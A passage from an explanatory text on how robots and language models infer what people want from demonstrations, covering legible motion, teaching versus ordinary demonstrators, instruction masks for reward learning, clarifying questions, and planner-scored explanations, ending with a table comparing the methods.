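P(G | path) ∝ P(G) exp(−C(path)) Z(Q, G) / Z(S, G)

Z(X, G) is the sum of exp(−C(path)) over every path from X to the goal G, where C(path) is the path's cost. If only the lowest-cost path counted, this would be the extra-cost formula from goal recognition. A program then gradually adjusts the movement to make the correct goal more probable early on.

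In user studies, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating a robot's movement made its goal easier to recognize, but only up to a limit. Movement that was too surprising confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

Persiani and Hellström extended the approach from arm movements to plans. Their method uses an ordinary planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the same goal. It scores each plan by how well a simulated observer could pick out the goal from four candidates at each step, and can subtract a penalty for length. Across nine domains, the plans chosen without the penalty were on average 1.54 times as legible and 2.09 times as long as the shortest plans. A small penalty reduced these ratios to 1.16 and 1.36.

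The extra length needed to make plans more legible depended on the domain. When the observer saw every action, the Campus plans became 1.32 times as legible with 10% more steps. In Blocks World, plans had to be more than six times as long to become 2.44 times as legible, and in the intrusion problems legibility did not improve. Some of the longest plans repeat loops of actions, much like the people pacing over coloured tiles. The simulated observer's confidence in the goal rises as the loops continue. But Persiani and Hellström did not test the plans on people, who might find them as confusing as an exaggerated arm movement.

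Legible movement can also help a user notice when a robot has misread a demonstration. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot's movement reveals the goal it has inferred for the user, rather than a goal of its own. A user who sees the arm curve towards the wrong cup can stop it before it picks anything up.

### When the demonstrator is not teaching

A robot may not know whether a person is teaching or just working. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake does more harm. Let H₀ be a person who is just doing the task and H₁ one who is teaching it. Let R₀ and R₁ be robots that assume the first and the second kind of person, and let U be the payoff that person and robot share. Then

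U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because teaching, by definition, works at least as well with R₀ as not teaching. So wrongly assuming that the person is teaching is never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't.

The red cup example shows why. Someone who wants any cup on the shelf, and isn't teaching, has a 1/8 chance of picking a red one three times in a row. If that happens, a robot that assumes the person is teaching will give the wrong goal, "move a red cup", a probability of 0.93. A robot that assumes the person isn't teaching will give it 0.67. If the person is in fact teaching "move a red cup", the second robot's assumption is wrong, but it still favours the right goal, with less certainty than it could have.

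Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the routes that people had taken over the coloured tiles. As the theorem predicts, a robot did worse when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed that they were just doing the task. But when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed no teaching did at least as well as the one that assumed teaching. This contradicts the first inequality, which assumes that the robot's model of a teacher is correct.

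Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations where teachers followed the model 70% of the time, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. The first robot was still more accurate in these simulations, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

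Using a model that better predicted people's routes did not help the robot either. A model can predict better on routes that already identify the reward but worse on ambiguous routes, where inference depends on accurate predictions. Unless the robot has an accurate model of how its user teaches, the safer default is therefore to interpret demonstrations as if the user were not teaching. Users can still help by choosing informative demonstrations, because the standard algorithm also learned more from them.

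### Adding words to a demonstration

Words can state directly what a demonstration only suggests. *Show or Tell?* (2020), a study of a cooperative teaching game, found evidence that differences in how teacher and learner perceived the scene hurt teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration, but that demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. Using both may therefore work better than using either alone.

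*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combined demonstrations with instructions for a robot arm that hands over a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the scene, including the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop. If the arm swings wide in a demonstration, the user may want it to avoid the laptop, the person or both. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o produces a mask, a list with m_j = 1 for each of the 19 numbers that matters and 0 for each that doesn't.

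The robot then learns a reward function r from the demonstrations, with an added penalty:

λ Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s with noise in j) − r(s)|

Training randomly changes a number marked irrelevant and penalises the reward function if its output changes. Deleting the marked numbers would be easier, but one wrong mark would then permanently hide something important from the reward function. With a penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mark. When GPT-4o produced the marks, deletion worked poorly and the penalty worked well.

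For vague instructions such as "Stay away", GPT-5 receives the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. It completes the instruction by explaining how the two paths differ. If the arm rose well above the shortest path, for example, the user probably meant "Stay away from the table". This is goal recognition from a detour, except that a language model, rather than a cost formula, judges the detour.

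Hwang and colleagues simulated users who liked, disliked or ignored being close to each of several objects and the angle of the mug. Five such features allow 242 possible preferences, so finding the right one would take at least eight yes-or-no comparisons, even perfect ones. They note that methods based on comparisons often need thousands in practice. Their method chose the better of two movements up to 15% more often than a method that read the instruction without a mask, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations.

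GPT-5 completed vague instructions correctly 76% of the time. Of the numbers marked as relevant, 53% were relevant when the instruction was vague, 71% when GPT-5 had completed it, and 79% when it was clear from the start. These tests covered only six preferences, each about a single object. The researchers also trained the reward function on the most accurate of five rounds of completed instructions, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use. On a real robot arm, which two experts guided by hand, the gap between the chosen movements and the best available one was 45% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than without masks.

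A mask does not fully specify the task. "The laptop matters" could mean that the user wants the mug near the laptop or away from it, and only the demonstration shows which. On the table of cups and books, "colour matters" rules out "move a cup" but not "move a red thing".

### Asking the user

Users often leave out the detail that matters because they don't realise it is unclear. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 question them. Their 388 participants spent five minutes specifying their preferences in one of three areas: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants to judge invented cases, asked others yes-or-no questions, and asked others open questions. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles.

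GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases. It predicted them better after asking questions than after reading a paragraph the person had written in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions always led to better predictions than the paragraph, although the difference was not statistically reliable for moral judgements. For articles, asking questions also worked significantly better than having people label examples, even when a program had selected a varied set. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

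The written paragraphs sometimes misled the model. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". On average, the model's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs about email addresses than with no information. Asking about an invented case such as "user@domain.edu" would have revealed the exception, because people can often judge a case more reliably than they can state their own rule.

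The researchers told GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer. It did not calculate which question would best split the possibilities. Tulli and colleagues' method for finding unstated subgoals chooses its questions systematically, but it needs a list of possible models of the task. GPT-4 can work without one and can raise a possibility that the user has never considered.

More recent systems use a person's actions to decide what they still need to ask. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had a person and a robot build a structure from coloured pieces. Each knew only how the structure should look from their own side. A language model predicted what the person would do under each possible target, compared the predictions with the person's actual moves, and updated the probability of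 each target. The robot could also ask for clarification. It needed fewer steps, and participants trusted it more, when it inferred the person's target than when it did not. The pilot study had only five participants, all graduate students.

### Checking explanations with a planner

Sometimes a demonstration already contains enough evidence, but the model doesn't use it well. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) divides the inference between two programs. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes explanations of what the person wanted. A planner then checks how sensible the person's behaviour would be under each explanation. Because the model proposes the explanations, the method doesn't need a list of goals written in advance, a requirement that limits ordinary goal recognition.

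Each explanation is a short Python program that takes the objects in a scene and returns goals, their order and any constraints. One such program specifies that the utensils go in a pot, upright and in order of size. Because it refers to properties such as size, the program also works in a kitchen with different utensils.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation, using the planner's estimate of how likely the demonstration would be under that explanation. The planner rejects an explanation if the demonstration doesn't achieve its goals. Otherwise it looks for other strategies that would have achieved them and samples many ways of carrying out each one. A strategy counts as sensible if there are many ways to carry it out with little effort, so one lucky movement has little effect on the estimate. If the person pulled a coaster closer before putting a mug on it, and placing the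 mug directly would have been easier, the explanation "put the mug on the coaster" becomes less probable.

The planner also estimates how unlikely the demonstration would be without each constraint. Suppose only one in ten ordinary ways of placing the mug would keep it upright throughout. A single demonstration with an upright mug then favours the explanation that includes "keep it upright" by 10 to 1, and three such demonstrations favour it by 1,000 to 1. The vision-language model receives the scores and the reasons for failures, then proposes better explanations. After several rounds, the robot uses the explanation with the highest score.

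On 25 simulated tasks that involved sliding blocks to parts of a table, the method succeeded in 30% of new scenes after one demonstration and 59% after three. The same kind of model without the planner's scores succeeded in 19% and 22%. The scores helped more with three demonstrations than with one. On ten harder tasks with conditions or counting, the method succeeded in 24% of new scenes after three demonstrations, compared with 14% without the scores.

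On four long tidying tasks with a real robot arm, success rose by 34 percentage points to 42% with one demonstration, and by 28 points to 57% with three. Without the planner's scores, success after three demonstrations was 10%. The 28-point gain is smaller than that difference, probably because it was measured against a stronger baseline that left the reconstructed scene out of the prompt. These figures measure whether the planned behaviour would achieve the task in a new scene, so they don't count dropped objects or missed grasps. The method inferred the intended program in three of the four tasks, and the versions without the planner's scores never did.

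Four tasks are too few for a precise success rate, but a difference of three successes to none is hard to attribute to chance alone. The method requires an accurate reconstruction of the scene and a planner that can already perform every action involved. In these tests, the actions were picking up, moving and placing objects.

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) use an approach that needs less computation and no planner. A language model writes programs that describe the behaviour itself, such as "wait for the green light, then go", and Bayes' rule gives more weight to the programs that predicted the person's past actions. This approach predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than other methods and matched people's accuracy in a grid world. But these programs describe what a person does, including their mistakes, so they don't show what the person would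 want when their routine fails.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Ambiguity it removes | Cost to the user | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting examples | Between goals that differ in the cases shown | Finding or staging those cases | Someone has thought of the rival goals |
| Demonstrations made to teach | Between goals the person expects the learner to confuse | A few extra steps | The person knows what is unclear, and the learner won't copy the extra steps |
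| Added words | Which features matter | A sentence per demonstration | The model connects the words to the right features |
| Questions | Any difference the user can judge, including cases nobody has shown | A few minutes of attention | Users can predict what they will want |
| Scoring with a planner | Between explanations that make the behaviour more or less sensible | Nothing beyond the demonstration | The scene, the costs and the person's options are known |

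A planner requires the least effort from the user, but it adds no new evidence, and a wrong assumption can make it confident in the wrong goal. If a colleague handed the user the red cup each time and the recording doesn't show this, the planner will treat leaving the blue cup untouched as a deliberate choice. A question or a contrasting example would expose the mistake. A few minutes of questions are worthwhile for a task that a robot will repeat for months, but most people would rather move a single cup themselves than answer ten questions.

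Combining the methods can keep the number of questions low. Zandonati and colleagues note that their robot uses only the best explanation, although the probabilities of the others could guide a conversation with the user. For example, after three freely chosen trips with the red cup, a robot that finds the cup gone and does nothing has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Asking "What should I move now?" is then worthwhile if the interruption would bother the user less than a third as much as the mistake would.
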